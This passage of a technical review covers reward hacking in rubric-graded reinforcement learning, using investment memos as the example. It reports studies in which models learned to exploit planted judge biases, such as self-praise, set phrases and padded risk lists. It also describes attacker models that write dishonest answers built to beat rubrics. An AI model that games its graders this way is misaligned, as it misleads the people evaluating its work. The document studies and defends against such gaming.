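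The 78.4% figure has a weakness too, because the panel's instructions may have led it to exaggerate how much worse the answers became. The panel had no rubric, but it was instructed to judge correctness partly by counting false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. An answer almost three times as long can have more false claims with the same error rate, and meeting more presence criteria was associated with a larger number of false claims but not a larger share. No human readers compared the answers, but the drop of nearly 3 points in conciseness probably reflects a difference they would notice.

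The overall decline was much smaller on HealthBench questions, more likely because of the questions themselves than the rubrics. The researchers connect the smaller decline with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which presence criteria hold 76% of the weight. Those rubrics can't explain the ratings in the table, because the same trained model answered both sets of questions and the panel rated the answers without any rubric. The result therefore doesn't show that training on a more balanced rubric would do less harm.

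Training lowered the overall rating in all four runs, but by less when the judge was stronger. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Developers who can afford a stronger judge should probably use one.

### Training with a planted bias

Nobody knows exactly which biases a real judge has or when a model began to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting the bias themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores an answer against the rubric and a second judge adds 0.5 to the reward if the answer has a chosen feature. The model is trained on the sum, while the researchers track the rubric score separately.

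Researchers planted four biases, each favoring a different feature: certain words, a friendly closing, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed layout. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each bias on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. In the other two, the favored feature was probably too rare for the model to discover, since GRPO can't reinforce a sentence that the model never writes.

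To explain the timing, Wang and colleagues looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking. They divided the odds of the feature in successful answers by its odds in unsuccessful ones. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers.

| Planted bias | Task | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly closing | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
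| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The model was slower to exploit features that tended to appear in bad answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often appears in good answers, training reinforces the feature along with the answers. The pattern comes from only six runs, but it also held when they changed the size of the bonus.

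Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly, except with the fixed layout. When asked directly, the model produced the favored words every time but the layout only 66% of the time. Wang and colleagues infer that a model exploits a bias more slowly when the favored feature is hard to write. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1. That fits the way GRPO divides by the standard deviation, though they don't offer this explanation.

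A model could probably discover easily that risk lists and hedges raise its score, and exploit this easily too. A model that has read many analyst reports already writes them, they often appear in otherwise decent memos, and they take no skill to produce. This too is an inference, because none of the planted biases involved financial text.

Models that learned to exploit a planted bias did worse on tests of the trained skill than models trained without one. On an instruction-following benchmark, they scored 23.7 to 27.3, compared with 33.3 for the model trained without a bias and 31.7 for the untrained model. On HealthBench, the model that learned self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 after unbiased training. But on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with an LLM judge, the model that learned self-praise on the instruction task scored higher than the one trained without a bias (10.5 versus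 8.5), so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have picked the wrong model.

### Finding the start of hacking

Wang and colleagues date the start of hacking to the first step where the reward has diverged from the rubric score and the planted feature has become common among high-scoring answers. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

A developer with an ordinary judge can't see the planted bonus, so the study also includes a detection agent that works without it. The agent reads the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what has changed, and then searches the steps in between. The best version's estimates for the six runs were off from the reference steps by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that judged each sampled step on its own missed three of the six runs entirely,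 and showing them the scores didn't help. A hedge can look sensible in a single memo, and only someone who knows how rare such hedges used to be can see the change.

This comparison used only runs in which hacking occurred, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted features were also easy to recognize from the wording or layout. A growing list of risks is similarly easy to recognize, but a shift in a memo's forecast toward consensus might not be.

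### Finance models trained on judges and rubrics

Developers have started to train finance models this way, but no published study seems to have tested one for the failure the Scale AI researchers found. Such a study would have judges compare the model's reports from before and after training without seeing the rubric, or check whether the new reports improve forecasts.

Xiao, Han and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *FinanceHarness*. They built a research agent on Qwen3.6-27B and trained it with GRPO on 172 machine-written examples. Rubric criteria made up 60% of the reward, and an LLM judge's assessment of coherence, grounding and research process made up the rest. They then tested the agent on 400 other questions, with separate criteria for facts available by a cutoff date and for later developments.

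| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 32.4% | 32.8% |
| Facts known by the cutoff | 45.7% | 46.2% |
| Later developments | 11.8% | 12.1% |

The changes are too small to show much in either direction. The overall score before training has a standard error of 0.8 points. Xiao and colleagues don't present the gain as a main result, and they don't report a comparison without the rubric.

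Their scoring of later developments is closer to a forecasting test than most rubrics are, but it could still reward a report for listing possibilities. The judge gives each criterion 0 to 4 points, with 1 point for a mention. A report that mentioned every later development but said nothing more about them would therefore score 25%, about twice the 12.8% of the best system in the main comparison. If a developer used this scale as a reward, a model could gain by naming many possible outcomes without saying which were likely, because the formula doesn't penalize naming outcomes that never happen.

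*AgentJet* (2026) reports a much larger improvement. Its developers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 1,000 synthetic financial questions. Half of the reward came from comparing the analysis with expert reports, and the rest from presentation and citations, with a penalty for using too few tools. The reward rose from about 0.50 to 0.75 over 200 steps. The model's score rose from 0.184 to 0.479 on the finance questions in DeepResearch Bench, an outside test of research reports.

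The agent probably learned to gather and organize evidence, because the score for whether citations supported its claims also rose, from 0.60 to 0.73. But its DeepResearch Bench score on other subjects rose even more, from 0.118 to 0.475, so the training seems to have taught it how to write research reports in general. That is useful but doesn't show better judgment about companies. The published results include no comparison with earnings or share prices.

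Some finance rubrics have the mix of criteria that the Scale AI researchers suspect causes problems. Lee and colleagues note that FrontierFinance's expert rubrics list many facts that the question doesn't request. A version of their rubric generator that rewards enumeration shows its largest gain on that benchmark. In *FinReportBench* (2026), 27 of the 35 criteria concern "institutional completeness", which includes front-page framing, compliance and page layout. Checking these makes sense for a report that a bank will publish, but using them as a reward would mostly teach a model to make its reports look professional.

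Other projects give the model less room to earn points with empty text. *FinWorld* (2025) uses Qwen3 as a judge, but only to compare the final answer with a standard one, so extra paragraphs shouldn't help. *Trading-R1* (2025), a different project from Trade-R1, gives points for a thesis's structure and evidence and also scores the rating against a correct label. A matching rating earns 1 point, and a strong buy loses 2.25 points when the label is strong sell. A hold loses points when the label is a buy or a sell, so Memo A's cautious hold would not always be safe. But the structure and evidence points don't depend on whether the argument led to the rating, so a model could still attach a generic thesis to a correct rating.

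## Tests that expose an empty investment thesis

A developer who suspects that a model attaches generic theses to its ratings can test the memos directly. Most of the tests below take hours, because they need only the memo, public documents and a few readers or judges. Comparing readers' forecasts with and without the memo takes much longer, because the developer has to wait for the company's results, but it is the only test here that measures how much information the memo adds.

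### Company swap

One test is to replace the company's name and figures in a memo with another company's and count the sentences that are still true. If the other company is Tarnbrook, an invented maker of payroll software for restaurants with consensus revenue of $900m, nearly all of Memo A is still true. Tarnbrook also has recurring revenue and competitors, and a forecast of $900m "in line with consensus" is as accurate for Tarnbrook as $500m was for Larkmoor. The figures have to be replaced too, because changing only the name would make the $500m forecast false, and so make it look like specific analysis. Memo B can't be adapted this way, because Tarnbrook has no college customers and therefore no renewal figures to substitute.

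The developer should also have the judge grade the swapped memo. The thesis looks empty if most sentences are still true and the score barely changes. But the judge needs Tarnbrook's filings. Without them, it can't know that Tarnbrook doesn't sell to colleges, so a flaw in the grading, rather than in the memo, would probably lead it to score the swapped Memo B as highly as the original.

*AnalysisBank* (2026) uses the same idea for the opposite purpose, to build a library of reusable patterns from expert reports. Its prompt tests whether a description would fit a hospital, a retailer and a defense contractor. A pattern that fits all three is general enough to be a good template, which also makes it a poor investment thesis.

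The closest published test that uses an LLM judge comes from forecasting. *TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads a series of numbers with related text, such as a weather report, writes out its reasoning, and then answers a question or makes a forecast. GPT-5.4 scored the reasoning from 1 to 5 on its consistency with an annotated example and on how well it supported the system's own output. The researchers then paired each sample with material from another sample, chosen at random, and had GPT-5.4 score the mismatched pairs.

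| Task | Score | Right sample | Wrong sample | Points above the minimum that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Consistency | 4.24 | 1.89 | 27% |
| Answering questions | Support | 4.72 | 1.45 | 12% |
| Forecasting | Consistency | 3.18 | 2.17 | 54% |
| Forecasting | Support | 3.26 | 2.53 | 68% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is specific to its sample. That seems right for the questions. For forecasts, though, reasoning taken from another sample still earns more than half as many points above the minimum of 1 as the original reasoning. Random pairing also makes the test easy, since it can match text about traffic with a forecast of solar power. Pairs from the same subject would probably have scored higher. Nobody compared GPT-5.4's scores with human ratings.

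A thesis can pass a swap test and still be wrong. Memo B, for example, would pass even if its writer had misread the procurement records. Similarly, when the TimeOmni-o1 system answered questions wrongly, GPT-5.4 still gave its reasoning an average support score of 4.43, compared with 4.90 when the answers were right.

A sound thesis can also fail the test because it applies to a whole sector. "State governments have frozen software budgets, so their suppliers will miss consensus" could be true of Larkmoor and five of its rivals and still be news to investors. The developer should therefore swap in both close rivals and unrelated companies, such as a restaurant supplier, to distinguish text that fits only the rivals, which may be a sector thesis, from boilerplate that fits the unrelated companies too.

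Swapping the company in a memo can distort the score. *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* (2024) measures a model's bias towards a company by how much its sentiment score for a text rises or falls when the company's name is added to the prompt. A famous replacement could raise or lower a memo's grade in the same way, so averaging over several companies is safer. If a language model does the editing, it may also invent facts. For *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), a second copy of the editing model compared each rewritten transcript with the original, and the researcher discarded any that fell short of the highest standard.

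### Reversal

In one test, several readers see only a memo's reasons, without its recommendation or forecast, and predict whether revenue will beat or miss consensus. If their answers split about evenly, the reasons don't support a view. Memo A's readers could cite sticky customers to predict a beat or slower spending to predict a miss. Memo B's readers would learn that consensus assumes nearly every college renews and that a third of them haven't, so most would expect a miss. Revenue suits this test better than the buy or sell rating because the share price may already reflect the lost colleges, in which case the same facts could reasonably support either rating.

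Asking a language model to argue the opposite case from the same reasons is a weak test of a thesis, because models can do this with almost any evidence. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models passages from 3,575 company filings and asked for a neutral score from −1 (bearish) to +1 (bullish). The models also had a role, such as a short seller, who profits when shares fall. The role wasn't supposed to affect the neutral score, but the four roles with the strongest effects moved it by 0.20 on average.

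When every role read the same eight passages instead of retrieving its own, 69% of that movement remained, so the models were mostly interpreting the same evidence differently. The effect ranged from 0.02 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B, and larger models' scores weren't reliably more stable. Asaad and colleagues had no correct scores to compare with, so they could show that the scores moved but not which ones were wrong.

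Checking facts doesn't catch reasoning that could support opposite conclusions. *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026), which studies judges of product recommendations, found that the same signal about a user could support opposite predictions even after the researchers filtered out fabricated claims. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives an example of a model that answered "no" to two opposite questions and changed its argument to justify each answer.

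Readers in a reversal test should therefore get neutral instructions, and the developer should check whether they already lean toward buying or selling. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) has a suitable design for this check. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote equal numbers of arguments for buying and selling each stock, and every argument predicted a price move of 5%. A reader that usually recommends buying after reading a balanced set like this would also tend to recommend buying after reading an empty memo.

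A developer with access to the model that wrote the memo can also change one of the reasons and see whether the forecast changes. Suppose the developer edits the procurement records to show that 86 of 90 colleges had renewed. If the model still forecasts $460m, the renewals weren't the real reason. The TimeOmni-o1 paper reports a similar test, which replaced one sentence about the size of an expected peak with five versions, from very low to very high. The average rank correlation between the versions and the forecasts was 0.74, and the highest version produced a higher peak than the lowest in 97% of samples. The edits were to the annotated text, not the system's own reasoning, so the result shows that the forecaster uses the text but doesn't show that the system's reasoning is good. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) applies the idea to law by replacing the name of a precedent with "Doe v.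 Roe" and checking whether the model's answer changes.

An honest hold can fail the reversal test too, because readers will split evenly on balanced evidence however well the writer has researched it.

### Claim extraction

A grader can split the memo into separate statements and count those that contain a quantity, a date and a condition that would prove them wrong, leaving out any that repeat consensus. If the count is zero, the memo makes no forecast of its own that anyone could check.

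Memo A has one claim of this kind, revenue of $500m next year, which doesn't count because it repeats consensus. Memo B has two about the future, that revenue will be $460m and that a third of the $120m will be missing if the remaining colleges renew at this spring's rate. It also has statements about past renewals and about what consensus includes, which a reader can check now. These should be counted separately, because a long list of facts about the past can be mistaken for a forecast.

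A language model may count badly even with clear rules. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies read managers' answers in 1,946 earnings calls. For one task, the models calculated a specificity ratio by counting the specific words, using Hope and colleagues' categories, and dividing by the length of the text. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.23 for this ratio, compared with 0.85 for a simple rating of sentiment. About the ratio's variation, 4% came from differences between calls on which the models agreed.

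This is probably too pessimistic for a short memo. The answers averaged about 3,900 words per call, the models were cheap when chosen in November 2025, and language models are known to be bad at counting words. Boustanifar and Mansouri also found that newer models disagreed less, but a substantial gap remained. A developer can avoid some of the problem by having the model list each claim with its number, date and exact wording, then using ordinary software to do the counting.

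Averaging results from several models is more useful for ranking texts than for setting a fixed standard. With seven models, the average was reliable enough to rank texts on ten of the study's thirteen measures, but reliable enough to use as an absolute score on only five. So a developer can probably say that Memo B makes more testable claims than Memo A, but shouldn't set a pass mark such as five claims.

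The larger weakness is that a precise claim can be wrong or trivial. "Larkmoor will report its annual revenue, which will exceed $100m, by March 31" has a quantity, a date and a clear way to fail, but no reader doubts it. Using the count as a reward would have the same problem as counting names and numbers. The count can show that a memo has nothing to test, but a high count is not evidence that the memo is informative.

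### Compression

Cut every repetition and every sentence that no outcome could contradict, then have the same judge grade the shorter version with the same rubric. Memo A becomes:

> We rate the shares Hold and forecast revenue of $500m next year, in line with consensus. A discounted cash flow model and peer multiples both suggest the shares are close to fair value.

On the earlier ten-criterion rubric, the shortened Memo A scores 9 out of 20, for the recommendation, the valuation, the discussion of revenue and the lack of errors. The text that the developer cut had earned the other 11 points. Memo B has almost nothing to cut, so it keeps its 9 points and the two memos tie. A large drop like Memo A's means that much of the score came from filler. The test doesn't measure whether the remaining text is worth reading, and here that text still only repeats the consensus view.

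How much a document shrinks when summarized may itself be informative. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) describes work by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, who had GPT-3.5 summarize company reports and earnings calls. The summaries were richer in information than the originals. When documents were very long relative to their summaries, share prices tended to adjust more slowly and investors tended to differ more in what they knew.

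But compression can also remove information that matters. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, had GPT-5.4 mini cut management's discussion in 300 quarterly filings to about 4% of its length. Two other models then read the original and the short version and rated each bearish, neutral or bullish. The rating changed between versions for 31.5% of filings. When the models reread the original, it changed for 7.0%, so most of the changes came from the compression.

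To find out what was missing, the researchers split the filings into single facts and labeled each as a headline result, context or boilerplate. Context meant caveats, comparisons and offsetting news. Its share fell from 25% of the facts in the filings to 9% in the summaries. They then took the summaries that had changed a call and put some of the missing facts back:

| Facts restored | Summaries that returned to the original call |
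|---|---|
| Context | 37% |
| Boilerplate, or facts chosen at random | 16–19% |

A caveat such as "excluding a one-off license fee, sales fell" can therefore be essential, even though it looks like a mere qualification. When Lee and colleagues told the compressor to keep whatever a reader needs to interpret each point, the share of changed calls fell to 21.2%, still about three times the rate from rereading. Cutting Memo A to a fifth is much milder than cutting a filing to 4%, but the developer should still separate caveats about a particular fact from general hedges.

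A judge may also lower the grade just because the text is short. Compressing an informative memo alongside the suspect one can test for this. If Memo B loses as many points as Memo A for the same cut in length, the judge is probably reacting to length.

### The generic control memo

Every score needs a baseline, which is the score of a control memo that is correct, on topic and about as long as the memos under test, but contains only consensus views and well-known facts. Memo A could serve as the control. The judge grades it with the same rubric, without being told which memo is the control. Only points above the control's score count as evidence of more than competent presentation.

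Suppose the generic memo scores 60 and two models' memos score 68 and 72. The second model's raw score is 6% higher than the first's, but its margin over the generic memo is 50% larger (12 points versus 8). A single generic memo isn't enough to set the floor, because its score depends partly on luck. If ten generic memos on the same company have a standard deviation of 5 points, one memo from each model doesn't clearly place either model above the floor.

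A generic memo scores 20 out of 20 on the Larkmoor rubric, so no memo can score above that floor. Chang and colleagues' control memos tested a different weakness, since their long ones contained errors. But their argument that a grading procedure must allow for withholding a ranking when its own checks fail also applies here, and full marks for a generic memo are a good reason to withhold one.

A score at or below the floor doesn't show that a memo is bad, only that the score is no evidence of quality. Memo B scored 9 points, far below the floor, yet it is the more informative memo. The control must also be a well-written generic memo, because a clumsy one sets the floor too low and makes every other memo look insightful.

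Researchers have built a similar control into a measure of explanations for simple questions. For Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, the control is a "vacuous" explanation that just restates the question and answer. For the question of where mushrooms keep fresh, it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One model predicts the answer *y* from this sentence *b* alone, and another predicts it from *b* and the real explanation *r*. The score is

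$$\text{REV} = \log P(y \mid r, b) - \log P(y \mid b)$$

If the real explanation raises the probability of the answer from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47 with natural logarithms. If it leaves the probability unchanged, the score is zero. Two older measures compared accuracy with and without the explanation. They scored vacuous explanations quite highly because a sentence that contains the answer makes the answer easy to predict.

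Chen and colleagues point out that an explanation can get a positive score for supporting a wrong answer, because *y* is whatever answer the explanation argues for. If *y* were the recommendation in an investment memo, the score would measure how well the memo supports that recommendation. *y* has to be the realized outcome for the score to measure whether the memo helps readers predict what happens.

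### Reader forecast

The developer chooses an event with a clear result, such as whether revenue misses consensus, and asks a reader to estimate its probability under three conditions. The reader sees only consensus and other public data in the first, the same data plus a generic memo in the second, and the same data plus the real memo in the third. Each forecast needs a separate session so that the reader can't carry anything over. After the companies report, the developer calculates the average Brier score for each condition.

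Here are invented results for several hundred companies, where one writer produced a memo like Memo A for each company and another produced one like Memo B:

| What the reader saw | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Consensus and public data | 0.230 |
| The same, plus a memo like Memo A | 0.230 |
| The same, plus a memo like Memo B | 0.215 |

Memos like B improve the score by 0.015, or about 6.5%, while memos like A don't improve it. For a well-calibrated reader, this improvement is the added information defined earlier, so the reader's forecast typically changes by the square root of 0.015, or about 12 percentage points, for example from 50% to 62%.

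The generic memo is a control, because reading any memo might affect the reader's forecasts. A longer prompt could make them more cautious, which would improve the score if the reader had been overconfident. If the generic memo had lowered the score to 0.225, only the remaining 0.010 of the improvement would be due to what Memo B's writer found.

A thesis is empty on this test if the real memo does no better than the generic one, and the test covers enough companies to rule out a worthwhile gain. If the reader gives the same probability with and without the memo, the score can't improve, so there is no need to wait for the results. If the probability changes, only the outcomes can show whether it moved in the right direction.

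Another company's memo can't be used in place of a generic one. In one TimeOmni-o1 example, solar output in the area of the grid operator 50Hertz had peaked at about 2,500 to 2,700 megawatts on each of the last three days, and the weather report for the next day included clouds and rain.

| Text the system received | Forecast peak (megawatts) |
|---|---|
| That day's weather | 1,144 |
| An uninformative placeholder | 2,414 |
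| Another day's weather | 1,758 |
| Actual peak | 1,090 |

The wrong weather text changed the forecast by hundreds of megawatts and happened to improve it on this day, which the researchers chose as an illustration. Over the full test set, both the placeholder and the wrong text made forecasts worse. Shuffling the inputs in the filings study had a similar effect on stock rankings. A mismatched memo therefore tests whether the details belong to the right company, while a generic memo is the better baseline for measuring added information.

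The result depends on the reader as well as the memo, because a reader who takes Memo B's "will be $460m" at face value may get a worse Brier score. To address this, evaluators can discount new memos by the β estimated from the writer's earlier ones, or use several readers and report the results for each.

### How many memos the forecast test needs

Good memos on share prices may have only a weak relation to what happens next. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, most correlations between models' rankings of companies and their returns on the day of the filing were between 0.02 and 0.08. To detect a correlation *r*, a study needs about

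$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{arctanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

independent cases. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning that 80% of such studies would detect a real correlation of that size. For *r* = 0.05, the formula gives about 3,100.

| Correlation | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 19,600 |
| 0.05 | 3,100 |
| 0.08 | 1,200 |
| 0.19 (text score and single forecasts in the political tournament) | 215 |

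The invented Brier scores imply a much larger effect, which is easier to detect. If Memo B's writer really improves the score from 0.230 to 0.215, the improvement has a standard deviation of about 0.11 per company, assuming a calibrated reader whose forecast always moves by 12 percentage points. Detecting it takes about 450 independent companies. With a correlation of 0.05, the score would fall only from 0.230 to 0.2294, a difference no reader would notice in a table.

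The developer can also use the same data to correlate the changes in the reader's forecasts with the errors of the forecasts made without the memo. This test needs fewer companies. In the example, the correlation is about 0.26, and about 120 companies are enough to detect it. The test is slightly easier to pass than a comparison of Brier scores, because the Brier score also penalizes a reader who moves in the right direction but too far.

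All these figures assume independent cases, and stocks on the same date are not independent. A fall in the market hits most of them, and a writer who prefers cheap stocks will be right or wrong about many of them together. If *m* memos share a date and their results have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth only

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent memos. With 100 memos and a correlation of 0.1, that is about 9. A developer who needs 3,100 independent cases would then need about 340 such dates, or 34,000 memos.

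The filings study treats each date as one observation, which avoids overstating its evidence. Its best-performing setup for Qwen3-32B had an average daily correlation of 0.076, with a standard deviation of about 0.30. The published statistics imply about 1,330 usable dates, from a sample of 45,964 filings. With that much variation, it would take about 270 dates to detect an average correlation of 0.05. At the sample's average of up to 35 filings a date, that could mean more than 9,000 filings. This exceeds 3,100 partly because of dependence between filings, and partly because the study gives a date with five filings as much weight as a busy one.

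Daily market moves don't affect the results of revenue forecasts, but companies' revenues still depend on a shared economy. A test that covers one good year for software therefore has fewer independent cases than memos.

### When the reader already knows the outcome

The forecast test fails if the reader model's training data includes the results. The model might then predict Larkmoor's revenue correctly without any memo, which would make Memo B look empty. A name or phrase in an empty memo could also cue the model to reproduce those results, and the developer would credit the memo's analysis with the better forecast.

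Hiding the company's identity helps less than it seems to. When the filings study replaced names, tickers and dates with placeholders, Qwen3-32B's correlation with same-day returns fell only slightly, from 0.0756 to 0.0717. The researchers conclude that the model wasn't relying on explicit identifiers to recall the outcomes. But the correlation with next-day returns fell more, from 0.039 to 0.028, and the masked filings still contained all their financial figures, which might be enough to identify a company.

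A model can often recognize a company without its name. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) swapped names in 2,182 passages and asked two models to identify the company. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 93% of the original passages and 60% of the altered ones, and GPT-4o was right on 89% and 56%. This also affects company swaps, because a judge that recognizes Larkmoor behind Tarnbrook's name may grade the text as if it were about Larkmoor.

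Outcomes can also leak through the materials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had access to the future values when it wrote the annotated reasoning for TimeOmni-o1's forecasting data, though it was instructed not to cite them. Many of the series are also years old, some from 2015 and 2016, so a recent language model may have been trained on text about how they continued. These problems don't explain why the wrong weather changed a forecast, but they make the system's accuracy weaker evidence of real forecasting ability.

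The safest approach is to turn off live search and use events that happen after the training data of every model in the test ends. A developer can have the memos written now, record the readers' probabilities under all three conditions, and keep both unchanged until the companies report. For older events, the developer can at least ask the reader for the outcome without giving it any documents, and drop the questions it answers correctly in detail. This check can find leaked knowledge but can't rule it out, because knowledge missing from a model's direct answer may still affect its probabilities.

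## Changing the rubric and the reward

If a generic control memo scores well, a developer can reword the criteria, change how their points add up, alter the training, or reward something other than the text. The smaller changes take little effort and work immediately, but a model can usually satisfy them without learning anything about the company. Rewarding forecasts comes much closer to what readers want, but it is slow and noisy.

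### Rewording the criteria

Most of Memo A's points came from criteria that a writer can meet with a phrase. A developer could make the same points depend on work, much as Chang and colleagues did when they reworded one criterion to demand arithmetic. For Larkmoor, the new criteria might look like this:

| Original criteria | Points | Stricter version | Text that would still meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
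| Names competition, macroeconomic, regulatory and execution risks | 7 | Ranks one risk first, with a probability, a cost in revenue and the first sign to look for | "Competition is the main risk (25%, $30m). Watch for price cuts." |
| Uses a valuation method | 3 | Shows the steps from forecast revenue to the value of the business | A correct calculation from the consensus forecast |
| States that the outlook is uncertain | 2 | Gives the probability that next year's revenue will miss consensus | "50%" |
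| Gives a bull case and a bear case | 2 | Gives a revenue figure and a probability for each case | "$520m and $480m, 25% each" |

Memo A has no probabilities and shows no calculation, so it would fall from 20 points to 6. Memo B would keep its 9 points, because its valuation follows from dividing $460m by $500m. But Memo A's writer could regain all 14 points in five minutes by making up a few numbers.

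Even made-up probabilities are better than "could" and "may", because a developer who keeps the memos can later compare the probabilities with what happened. The rubric doesn't include that comparison, so it rewards made-up probabilities as much as researched ones.

### Changing how the points add up

The Scale AI researchers suspected that rubrics made up mostly of presence criteria had encouraged their model's long, inaccurate answers. A developer could respond by adding more absence criteria, such as "contains no risk that would apply unchanged to most companies". Suppose the developer adds 12 points of these to the original Larkmoor rubric, and Memo B meets them all while Memo A meets none. Memo B then wins by 21 points to 20, out of 32. But a blank page would score 14 points, or 44%, because it contains none of the listed faults.

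A length limit saves readers time, but it doesn't make a memo informative unless the rubric already rewards the right things. On the original rubric, the five words "Risks: competition, recession, regulation, delays" earn 7 points, while Memo B's 22-word sentence about renewals at 90 colleges earns nothing. A model with a tight word limit would therefore cut the finding first and keep the list.

A cap changes the ranking more reliably. If *R* is the ordinary score, the capped score is

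$$R' = \begin{cases} R & \text{if the memo makes a testable claim} \\ \min(R,\; 0.40) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Memo A's only testable claim doesn't count because it repeats consensus, so the cap lowers the memo's score from 1.00 to 0.40, just below Memo B's 0.45. When the thesis was an ordinary criterion, it had to be worth more than 11 points to reverse the ranking. The cap reverses it without any weight, because it makes the thesis a condition for the other points. It also discourages padding, since a generic memo that has reached 0.40 gains nothing from listing an eighth risk.

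However, the cap can reward a model for disagreeing with consensus without a real reason. Suppose a model writes four memos like Memo A, and one of them changes the forecast to $490m because of "softer renewals". That memo scores 1.00 and the others 0.40, so training would quickly reinforce any unsupported disagreement that avoids the cap. An honest writer who checked the renewals and found no reason to differ from consensus would still score 0.40.

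*CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a veto, a harsher version of the cap. At each training step, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the judge flags the model as exploiting a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a new one that forbids the exploit, and any answer that breaks the new one gets a reward of zero. Otherwise, the judge adds or sharpens a criterion based on the main difference in quality between the two answers.

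This removes the need for an expert to foresee every kind of filler. Li and colleagues report that, of the methods they tested, only CARE had a win rate against the reference answers that kept rising throughout 300 steps. But they trained on general instructions, for which GPT-4.1 can write a good reference answer. If the reference answer for Larkmoor resembled Memo A, the judge would have nothing to contrast the filler with.

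### Attacking a rubric before training

A developer can also look for loopholes in a rubric before training begins. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how easily a dishonest answer can beat an honest one under a rubric written by a language model. Each of their 169 tasks supplies a few documents and asks for a conclusion the documents can't support, which an honest answer has to point out. A certificate for each task lists what an honest answer must say and must not claim.

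Eleven models wrote rubrics without seeing the certificates. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an attack, an answer meant to score as highly as possible whether or not it was honest. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the attack and an honest answer, and Opus 5 checked the attack against the certificate. An attack succeeded if it violated the certificate and scored at least as well as the honest answer.

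One task requires a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no prevention trials and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on prevention for "0.0%", as if the lack of trials proved that the drug has no effect. The attack's answer of 0.0% scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36. A finance rubric that requires a dated probability could easily have the same flaw.

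On the main set of 150 tasks, attacks succeeded against 8% of rubrics written by the best model and 26% of those written by the worst. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. A crude rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalized hedging failed on 64% of the hard tasks, and rubrics from seven of the eleven models failed at least as often. Qin and colleagues suggest that specific criteria can help an attacker by naming the claim to make. Rubrics from the four best models failed less often than the crude one, so specific criteria don't necessarily make a rubric easier to attack.

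Rubrics built from the certificates failed on none of the hard tasks, but this is weaker evidence for them because the same certificates decided whether an attack was dishonest. The failure rates also depend heavily on the model that checks the attacks. For one set of rubrics, with the same attacks and scores, the attack success rate on the hard tasks was 33% with Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

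The attacks are also a worst case. In a smaller test without an attacker, a model wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 hard tasks. On the 13 tasks where at least one answer was honest, the rubric never ranked a dishonest answer first. This is reassuring for a developer who picks the best of five memos, but training applies much more optimization pressure than choosing among five answers.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks to repair rubrics. An attacker model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms the defect. A repair model then revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

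Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The better answer ranked higher 77.1% of the time with the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1% with the unrepaired ones and 74.0% with the best competing method. Most of the gain depended on the attacker writing actual bad answers, since accuracy was only 71.7% when it just described possible defects. The number of criteria barely grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 per rubric in one test), so the gain came from better criteria.

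They also trained three small models on each method's rubrics, and their own rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. GPT-4.1 judged those comparisons, so they are weaker evidence of better answers than human comparisons would be. However, the lead held on the measures that adjust for length and formatting.

For Larkmoor, the attacker would only need to submit Memo A, which meets all ten criteria. The rubric then changes only if the quality judge recognizes that Memo A is empty. If the judge considers it a competent report, the attack fails. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can pass into the rubric. A developer could avoid this by telling the judge which memos are generic controls.

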